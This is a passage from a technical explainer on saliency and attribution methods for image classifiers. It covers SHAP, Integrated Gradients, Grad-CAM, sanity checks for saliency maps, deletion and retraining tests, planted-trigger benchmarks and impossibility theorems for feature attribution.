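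Two related methods avoid the fixed square. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the output high. LIME switches whole regions on and off and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula is a *surrogate*, or simple stand-in, for the network, but only for images close to the original.

*SHAP* is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Features are added to the reference input one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output it causes. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders.

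Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). If x₁ changes from its reference value to its input value first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the reference to the input. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

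Calculating the Shapley value exactly is infeasible for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features even if each pixel counts as a single feature, and a single ordering of them takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP therefore approximates the Shapley value, and one variant, GradientSHAP, uses gradients to do this.

### From scores to colours

The user must first choose a target class, usually the one the network predicted. When that prediction is wrong, it helps to make a second map for the correct class, which may show that the network responded to the right object but not strongly enough.

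The next choice is whether to keep the gradient's signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where the sign often depends on the background. For example, brightening a ball lowers the "ball" logit if the ball is dark on a bright background, but raises it if the ball is white on a dark background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative.

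Taking absolute values can also hide a finding. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions had positive scores and their interiors negative ones, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown each lesion as one bright spot. To keep the signs visible, many maps use two colours, such as red for evidence in favour and blue for evidence against.

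Finally, the software has to convert scores to brightness. A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and if they set the scale, almost everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile, so the top 1% share the maximum brightness. Many programs also stretch every map to run from 0 to 1. A map whose highest score is 5 can then look identical to one whose highest score is 0.05, so brightness is not a valid way to compare the strength of evidence between two images.

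### Cost and resolution

Nishankar and colleagues measured the average time per map for most of these methods on eight image networks, using one graphics processor and images of 224 by 224 pixels. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, ran on only one of the networks.

| Method | Computation for one map | Finest detail | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One backward pass | Pixel | 32 |
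| Gradient times input | One backward pass | Pixel | 22 |
| SmoothGrad | One backward pass per noisy copy | Pixel | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | One partial backward pass | Grid cell | 27 |
| AttnLRP | One backward pass with altered rules | Pixel | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | One backward pass per step | Pixel | 480 |
| RISE | One forward pass per random mask | Part of a mask | 670 |
| LIME | One forward pass per altered copy | Image region | 1,488 |
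| Occlusion | One forward pass per patch position | Patch | 11,011 |

SmoothGrad repeats the single-gradient computation, so it can't be faster, and differences of a few milliseconds in this table aren't meaningful. The large gaps are real and come from the number of passes. A 16-pixel square moving in steps of 8 pixels has 729 positions on an image of this size, and each position needs its own pass. At eleven seconds per image, this is acceptable for one disputed X-ray but not for a million images.

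### Vision transformers

Many current vision models are transformers, which represent each image patch as a list of numbers called a *token*. In each layer, *attention* adds information from other tokens to each token, using weights that the network computes separately for each image. The original vision transformer also has a class token, which collects information from the patches and which the network uses to make the final prediction.

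Most of the older methods still run on vision transformers. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion need no changes. Grad-CAM needs the patch tokens arranged back into a grid and a careful choice of layer. In the original design, only the class token reaches the output, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore read the activations at the start of the last block. Such details affect the results. For the same transformer, their measure of how much a Grad-CAM map changes when the image is altered slightly was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

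Other methods use the attention weights directly. *Attention rollout* combines them across layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token:

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_(L−1)

A_L is the table of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, or "heads". I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the part of each token that skips the attention step, and R₀ = I. The formula doesn't include a class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) criticises attention methods for treating all heads alike, and notes that a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the output.

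AttnLRP extends relevance propagation with rules for the attention step, but its published rules cover only the standard form of attention. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) revises the rules to also assign relevance to the signals that encode each patch's position. On the DeiT family of models, this improved results by about 4 points on average when the test removed the least relevant parts of the image first. Results were slightly worse in half the cases when the test removed the most relevant parts first.

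Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as the low-compute default for transformers, except those that use *linear attention*, a faster approximation of standard attention. On the original vision transformer, the map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object for 93% of images. On the two linear-attention models, it did so for 70% and 55%, compared with about 61% for a random point. Linear attention seems to spread information so evenly over the final grid that the grid retains little information about location.

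Even the good figures make the method look better than it is, because the boxes are large and central. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map's total brightness fell within the object's exact outline, no method tested this way exceeded 60% on any network. VarGrad, which maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. These scores measure how well a map finds the object, not how faithful it is. One of the benchmark's two faithfulness measures showed no difference between the methods, and the other was inconclusive. The recommendation is reasonable for someone who needs a quick picture, but it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM best reflects what a transformer computes.

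Integrated Gradients and LRP are also still widely used because they scale well, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). That study adapts LibraGrad, a newer gradient method, to score the directions a sparse autoencoder has learned inside a vision transformer.

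## Checking that a saliency map depends on the model

An edge detector is a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. On the taxi photo it would outline the bonnet, the windows and the letters of "cab", and many people would accept the result as a saliency map. But the result contains no information about the classifier, because the edge detector doesn't use it. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular attribution methods behave much like edge detectors. Nobody could have discovered this just by looking at maps of a trained network.

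### Random weights and random labels

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random values. They started with the layer that computes the logits and worked down to the first convolution in 17 stages. At each stage they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained. A network with random weights cannot recognise objects, so a map that explains the trained network should change when the weights are randomised.

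They measured similarity with rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps, and both averaged almost exactly 0 when gradient maps of 50 photographs were compared with pure noise.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot show how the images relate to their labels.

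The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For example, Guided Backpropagation's maps of a child's X-ray were virtually indistinguishable whether the network had been trained to estimate bone age or had completely random weights. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results, as their maps still looked like the object after randomisation, but the signed rankings of the pixels no longer correlated with the original rankings.

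Part of the 2018 result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own experiments, the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not depend on the later layers, including the one that computes the logits, so the failure remains but is less complete than Adebayo and colleagues reported.

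### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a network with one convolutional layer of many random filters. They proved that the network's Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The plain gradient of the same network is approximately noise.

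A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) illustrates the reason. A filter fires only if multiplying its weights by the pixel values gives a positive total. Suppose that four filters fire, with weights (0.9, 0.4), (0.9, −0.4), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, −0.9), and that the logit's derivatives with respect to their outputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The plain gradient is

(0.9, 0.4) − (0.9, −0.4) + (0.4, 0.9) − (0.4, −0.9) = (0, 2.6)

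which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation discards the two negative derivatives, leaving

(0.9, 0.4) + (0.4, 0.9) = (1.3, 1.3)

For a class with the opposite derivatives, it would keep the other two filters and give (1.3, −1.3). The first number, which matches the patch, is 1.3 for both classes. It is always positive because every filter that fires points at least partly towards the patch. With many filters, the contributions to the second number largely cancel, leaving a copy of the patch.

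Guided Backpropagation copies the input image more sharply when the network's filters are small, because fewer filters are needed to reproduce a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a good copy takes at most about a thousand filters when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Their proof assumes random weights, so it does not apply directly to trained networks. But when they applied Guided Backpropagation to a trained network and a photo of a tabby cat, the maps for the predicted class and for randomly chosen classes were almost the same.

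Some versions of LRP fail for a related reason. Sixt and colleagues examined a popular version that passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a table of numbers that are all zero or positive, and repeated multiplication by such tables pulls different starting points towards the same answer. As a small example, suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that each step back turns relevance (a, b) into (0.8a + 0.4b, 0.2a + 0.6b):

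| Steps back | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.34) |

After five layers, it hardly matters whether the relevance started at the first neuron or the second, so if one stood for "cat" and the other for "dog", their maps would be nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues found this in a real network, where the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photo that contained both animals. Across 200 images, methods with this problem had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1 between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

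The LRP rule that is equivalent to gradient times input avoids this problem because it keeps negative contributions. DeepLIFT also avoids it, and was the only method with a modified backward pass that passed the test. A common compromise uses the gradient-like rule in the final layers and the positive rule in the convolutional layers. In one network that used this compromise, the final layers could brighten or dim whole regions of the map but could not change which details appeared within them.

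Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because standard test photographs contain a single labelled object, so a map that ignores the class rarely looks wrong. More recently, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proposed a single theory to explain both Guided Backpropagation and LRP in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They propose reading the maps as the input information a network uses, rather than as scores for pixels. That may describe the maps fairly, but it doesn't help someone find which pixels favour "cat" over "dog".

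### Why Integrated Gradients still shows the object

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by a factor taken from the photograph, which stays the same when the weights change. Take three pixels with values 0, 0.9 and 0.1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Derivative, trained network | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
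| Derivative, random network | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Product, random network | 0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

If a map ignores signs, pixel 2 is the brightest and pixel 1 is black for both networks. If it keeps them, one network's pixel ranking is the reverse of the other's.

In an earlier workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the attribution scores. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied in *A Note About*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in the handwritten digits used in the workshop paper are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives all of them a score of zero whatever the weights. Sundararajan and Taly showed that these shared zeros push the rank correlation close to 1. When they left those pixels out, randomising just the output layer lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Two random gradients multiplied by the same digit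 give 0.42, so nothing from the trained network seems to have survived. With the signs restored, the correlation dropped to 0.

Randomising the weights also shrank the total score towards zero, as completeness requires when the logit falls. Stretching every map to the same brightness range would hide this drop.

Sundararajan and Taly conclude only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy. The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because the scores do depend on the weights, but a picture without signs can hide this. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the input factor from Integrated Gradients. The SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell by almost half, and the maps began to look random after a few layers had been randomised. They advise users to make maps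 with and without the factor, which takes little extra work and shows how much of the visible shape comes from the photograph.

A convolutional network can produce a saliency map that outlines objects before it has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions fire. In an area of uniform colour, all of them fire or none do, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, which makes the outline visible in the map.

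### The dispute over the test

The choice of photographs can cause a method to fail this check. If a picture has one centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to that object, and accurate maps of the two would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one task, they split the classes into two groups, placed a photograph from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from the first group. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both halves of the image for a random one.

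Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. But their evidence consists of example pictures, and it doesn't rule out that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class. A network trained to disregard baboons may barely respond to them in any layer, so a map that showed whatever the network responds to, regardless of class, would also show only the espresso.

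The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four saliency methods on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. All four did well on EfficientDet-D0, but Guided Backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method returns much the same map as the plain gradient. The scores are rough because they came from judging 15 detections by eye, but the explanation for Guided Backpropagation is convincing. A method's result on Inception v3 is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a network built from different parts.

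*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two more general objections. The first concerns the similarity measure, SSIM, which depends on how strongly two maps vary together. Two maps of independent noise do not vary together at all, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well in 2018.

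The second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If an early layer doesn't respond to a stretch of grass, no later layer, trained or random, can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the grass dark in both cases. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as large as another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the large group a positive total. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that gives the small group only about a 3% chance of contributing more than the large one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so the maps should have been similar too.

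Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measuring how far the output fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This result is consistent with the finding that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class. In a photo with a single object, a map that redraws the parts the network responds to most strongly will cover that object, and blurring the object lowers the output.

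Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's entropy, a standard measure of disorder, increases, rather than comparing two maps directly. No method scored best across the networks and datasets.

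Researchers still use the original test for new methods, some more cautiously than others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can establish. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary check. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises every layer at once, which avoids leaving early layers intact. On 100 photographs, the correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.28, and the areas they selected overlapped by only 4%.

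The test is most useful as a pass-or-fail check, as Binder and colleagues recommend. A map that stays the same while the logits change completely cannot show what the randomised layers learned. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and the method whose maps change most after randomisation is not necessarily the most faithful. For a particular classifier, an analyst can run the test with signed scores and then make a second map for a different class. Comparing maps across classes is often more informative because it leaves the trained network intact.

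### Shifted inputs and manipulated maps

A map can also depend on how software stores the image. Let a network compute f(x) = 2x, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 6. Now suppose that an engineer adds 10 to every stored input and changes the network to g(x) = 2x − 20 to compensate. The same picture now arrives as 13, and the output is still 6:

| | f(x) = 2x | g(x) = 2x − 20 |
|---|---|---|
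| Stored input | 3 | 13 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference stored as 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference shifted to 10 | – | 6 |

The two networks give the same output for every picture, yet gradient times input gives 6 for one and 26 for the other. Kindermans and colleagues proposed that a saliency method should give the same result for both networks, a requirement they called *input invariance*. Integrated Gradients meets it if the reference shifts with the data, so the user should choose a reference picture, such as a black image, rather than the number zero. Gradient times input fails because it has no reference to shift. The issue arises whenever a program subtracts an average colour from its images.

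Small changes to the picture itself can have large effects too. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2017 that someone can alter an image imperceptibly so that the predicted class stays the same but the saliency map changes markedly. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), whose work Kokhlikyan and colleagues summarise, also found that nearly invisible changes could easily manipulate explanations. A function with a fine ripple shows how this is possible:

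f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x)

The derivative is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.00314, although the output rises by only about 0.003 between these points. Deep networks can have many such small fluctuations, which barely affect the logit but dominate its gradient.

Both gradients in this example are correct, but a viewer takes the map as a description of the network's response to the picture, when it describes a response that would vanish after an invisible change. Replacing ReLUs with a smoother function makes maps harder to manipulate, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that it also improved a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of small changes. The smoothed network differs slightly from the one in use, so the user should check that its outputs still agree with the original's.

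Someone who controls the network can also make its explanations misleading. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Viering and colleagues, who could change Grad-CAM maps at will by slightly modifying the network, and by Slack and colleagues, who built a biased classifier and hid its bias from LIME and SHAP. An auditor who receives both the model and the maps from a vendor should therefore regenerate the maps independently, though even this would not expose a network built to produce misleading maps.

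### Deleting pixels

A *deletion test* checks a map against the network's behaviour. It removes the highest-scoring pixels, usually in several steps, and records how far the output falls. Suppose a photo of a cab has a logit of 10. Removing the top tenth of pixels lowers it to 4 using one map and to 7 using another, while removing a random tenth lowers it to 9. The first map's top pixels therefore have more influence on the logit. Some researchers also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first. With a good map, the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

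But removing a pixel means putting something else in its place. A photo with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the patches instead of the missing evidence. Black squares on a taxi could add evidence for another class, such as a chessboard. Binder and colleagues filled the patches with a blurred copy of the same image, which keeps the colours roughly right. They admit that the result is still partly implausible and that a different fill would give different scores.

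Random noise may be too easy a baseline for saliency maps to beat. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a completely randomised network scored slightly better on deletion tests than maps of random noise. The network had learned nothing, so the advantage presumably came from its architecture. Maps from a randomised copy of the network being explained are therefore a fairer baseline.

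Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy in 2018. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should be due to the loss of useful information rather than to the images being unfamiliar. According to Sixt and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly in this test, and both did worse than deleting pixels at random.

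The result casts doubt on both methods, but retraining also changes what is being tested. If the original classifier relied only on the caption "cab", an accurate map would select the letters. Once they were deleted, a new network could learn to recognise the vehicle and do just as well, so the accurate map would fail the test. The test measures whether the selected pixels contain information that the rest of the image can't replace, whereas an explanation should identify what a particular network used. Training a new network for every method and every amount of deletion also takes a lot of computation.

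Deletion, retraining and randomisation tests thus rank the same methods differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite a study in which Tomsett and colleagues ran basic checks on the faithfulness measures themselves and found them unreliable. A single faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence for choosing a method.

### Networks with planted triggers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a network so that they know which part of an image determines its output. One way is to add a small patch, the *trigger*, to some training images and give all of those images the same wrong label. The network learns to output that label whenever the trigger appears, so a faithful saliency map for that output should highlight the trigger.

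In 2023, Casper and colleagues used this approach to test 16 attribution methods from a widely used software library. They measured the average per-pixel difference between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

Comparing a saliency map with a blank map is a harsh test when the trigger is small, because the blank map then has little error. Suppose a trigger covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those 100 pixels, so its average error is 0.01. A map that gives the trigger the full score of 1 and every other pixel a faint 0.05 has an average error of about 0.05, five times as large, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger at once. Yet a map that highlighted just one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat the blank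 one. The benchmark shows that most of these maps spread their scores well beyond the trigger, but not that people would fail to find it.

A planted trigger is also an easy case in one respect, because it is compact and has a clear position. A method that does well on triggers might still do poorly on a shortcut such as blur.

### Radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often compare saliency maps with outlines drawn by experts. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods this way on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a radiologist. Chapagai and colleagues reported similar results in 2026.

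Comparing a saliency map with a radiologist's outline does not measure faithfulness, because the outline shows where the disease is, not what the network used. If a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map would highlight the tag and score zero against the outline. A method that always highlights the middle of the lungs would score much better, even though its map would not show that the classifier relies on the tag.

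A low score can therefore have at least two causes. The map may misrepresent the network, or the network may rely on the wrong part of the image. To tell these apart, an analyst can cover the highlighted area outside the outline, ideally with matching background from another X-ray, and check whether the logit falls. If it does, the map has probably highlighted something the network uses, and the analyst should examine the classifier before the saliency method.

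## What an attribution score does and does not imply

An attribution map can depend on the model and still mislead its reader. People commonly take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero to mean that the network ignores the feature. An engineer relies on the second reading when they clear a pneumonia classifier because the hospital tag scored zero. Liu and colleagues also relied on it in a study of clinical trials, where they took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites that study and proves that neither reading is reliable for Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

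### Two misleading scores

Take a model with a single feature, t, and a reference input of 0. Completeness alone then fixes the score, which must equal the output at t minus the output at 0. Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore agree. The first example is

f(t) = |t − 1|, at t = 2

The output is 1 at t = 2 and also 1 at t = 0, so the score is 0. Yet raising t to 2.1 raises the output to 1.1. The output falls as t goes from 0 to 1 and climbs back as t goes from 1 to 2, and the two movements cancel. The second example is

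f(t) = 3 − |t − 3|, at t = 4

The output is 2 at t = 4 and 0 at t = 0, so the score is +2. But raising t to 4.1 lowers the output to 1.9.

Both scores are correct, but each compares the output at the real input with the output at the reference, while the reader wants to know what happens close to the real input. With several features, a score may not even show what would happen if one feature were reset to its reference value. In the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example, Integrated Gradients assigned x₂ a score of zero, although resetting x₂ from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

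### Why no rule for reading the scores is safe

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases within some range around its current value. The user sees only the attribution scores and chooses an answer using some rule, possibly a randomized one. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test and judge the rule by its specificity and sensitivity. *Specificity* is the rule's lowest probability of answering "rising" across all models whose output rises, and *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of answering "falling" across all models whose output falls.

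A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both. One who always answers "rising" gets 1 and 0. The two numbers add up to 1 for any such guess, and the theorem states that a rule based on the scores cannot guarantee more:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The same holds for other pairs of answers, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same". The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. *Linear* here means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

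The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that at least part of the reference lies outside the range in question. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

The proof changes the model outside the range the user is examining. In the second example, the output falls steadily between t = 3 and t = 5. Outside that range, a straight line can connect the output at t = 3 to any output at t = 0. If the output at t = 0 is 0, the score is 2, as before. If it is 2, the score is 0, and if it is 7, the score is −5. The score can therefore take any value while the model's behavior between 3 and 5 stays the same.

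Functions with opposite behaviours can also have the same score. The function f(t) = t/2 also has a score of 2 at t = 4, but it rises. If a rule returns "falling" with probability h when the score is 2, it is correct for the falling function with probability h and for the rising one with probability 1 − h. Its worst-case accuracies on falling and rising functions therefore add up to at most 1. The argument extends to models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of the other features leaves this feature's score unchanged.

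This result concerns guarantees, and it doesn't show that a particular trained network's scores are no better than chance, since training may rarely produce the functions used in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors for the very simple functions axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For some reference inputs, the sign of the score at x = 1 differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

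### Trained networks and repeated queries

To see whether real training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained each network's outputs on 20 test examples. For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the example with that feature moved by up to 10% of its range. The networks' outputs on these copies showed whether raising the feature helped more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

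Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all five methods were near chance.

The tabular results are more informative than the image results. Each image feature was a single pixel, and moving one pixel by a tenth of its range barely affects most classifiers. A method could therefore fail this test on images and still pick out a region whose removal affects the classifier's output.

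The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to a feature, change the feature to random values within the range and run the model each time. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. A bump of height ε in the output is then about 2ε/L wide, so a random value from a range of length δ lands on it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). With n runs, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects the bump with probability

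1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a bump of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may matter in combination. For ten watermark pixels and the same figures, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. At roughly 15 milliseconds per run, the speed implied by the occlusion timings above, that takes five minutes. This is practical for a suspected hospital tag but infeasible for every pixel of an X-ray. A saliency map can suggest which few regions to test.

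### When a score is informative

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the output is a weighted sum, a complete and linear method gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its distance from the reference, so dividing the score by that distance gives the weight. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete and uses no reference. By definition, the gradient correctly predicts how the output responds to a small enough change in the input.

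But the user doesn't know how small is small enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable and has bounded outputs, the gradient is not informative because, as with the ripple described earlier, a tiny bend near the input can give the function any gradient. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

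Attribution scores can be informative when more is known about the model. Gradients become informative if the function's steepness and curvature have low enough limits, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Another remedy is to show that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input rather than at one point. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work, but this advice is easy to apply to images. An analyst can recompute a saliency map for slightly altered copies of a photograph and distrust the parts of the map that change.

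*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) abandons completeness as too restrictive. It keeps linearity and builds explanations from very simple functions whose attributions are easier to justify. Dropping completeness removes one premise of the theorem, but users still need to know what they can conclude from the new scores.

### Features that vary together

A score can describe the model correctly and still mislead people about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, X₁ and X₂. The label Y is 1 or −1, X₂ is unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. X₂ could be glare, and X₁ a measurement distorted by it. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the glare and recovers Y exactly.

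If Y is 1 and the glare is 5, then X₁ is −4. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives X₁ a score of −4 and X₂ a score of +5. X₂ gets the larger score even though it carries no information about the label on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. Deletion tests would not expose the problem, because removing X₂ does make the model's predictions worse. A doctor who saw a high score for patient age might conclude that age predicts the disease, when the model uses age only to correct a blood pressure reading.

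Correlated features cause a different problem when people rank them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can meet three requirements at once:

- It is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

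The result assumes the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in a correlated group, some trained models rank the first higher and others the second. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for every model, so a ranking that is both contradicts the models that rank the features the other way. The proof checker Lean has verified this four-line proof.

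The theorem follows almost directly from its condition, that retrained models rank the features differently, so its importance depends on how often this happens. Caraker and colleagues show that it is expected when training is random and treats the correlated features alike. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit model example, income and debt-to-income ratio could each rank first in about half of 20 retrained models. The problem disappears if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the algorithm favours one feature by design.

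Users may have to choose between attribution scores that stay stable across retraining and scores that describe one particular model. Caraker and colleagues average the absolute SHAP values of many retrained models, which makes interchangeable features tie. With 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of the rankings flip. This average describes what such models tend to learn from the data. Someone who must explain a decision by one deployed model needs that model's own scores, and doesn't need them to stay the same after retraining.

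Deep networks show similar instability. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared attribution maps from networks that differed only in their random seed. All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. Each map may still be accurate for its own network, but the maps are a poor basis for claims about which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease.

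### What input gradients encode

Many attribution methods assume that pixels with large gradients matter more to the prediction. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests this by ranking the pixels of each training image by gradient size. It then trains one new network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked ones. If the assumption holds, the first network should be more accurate.

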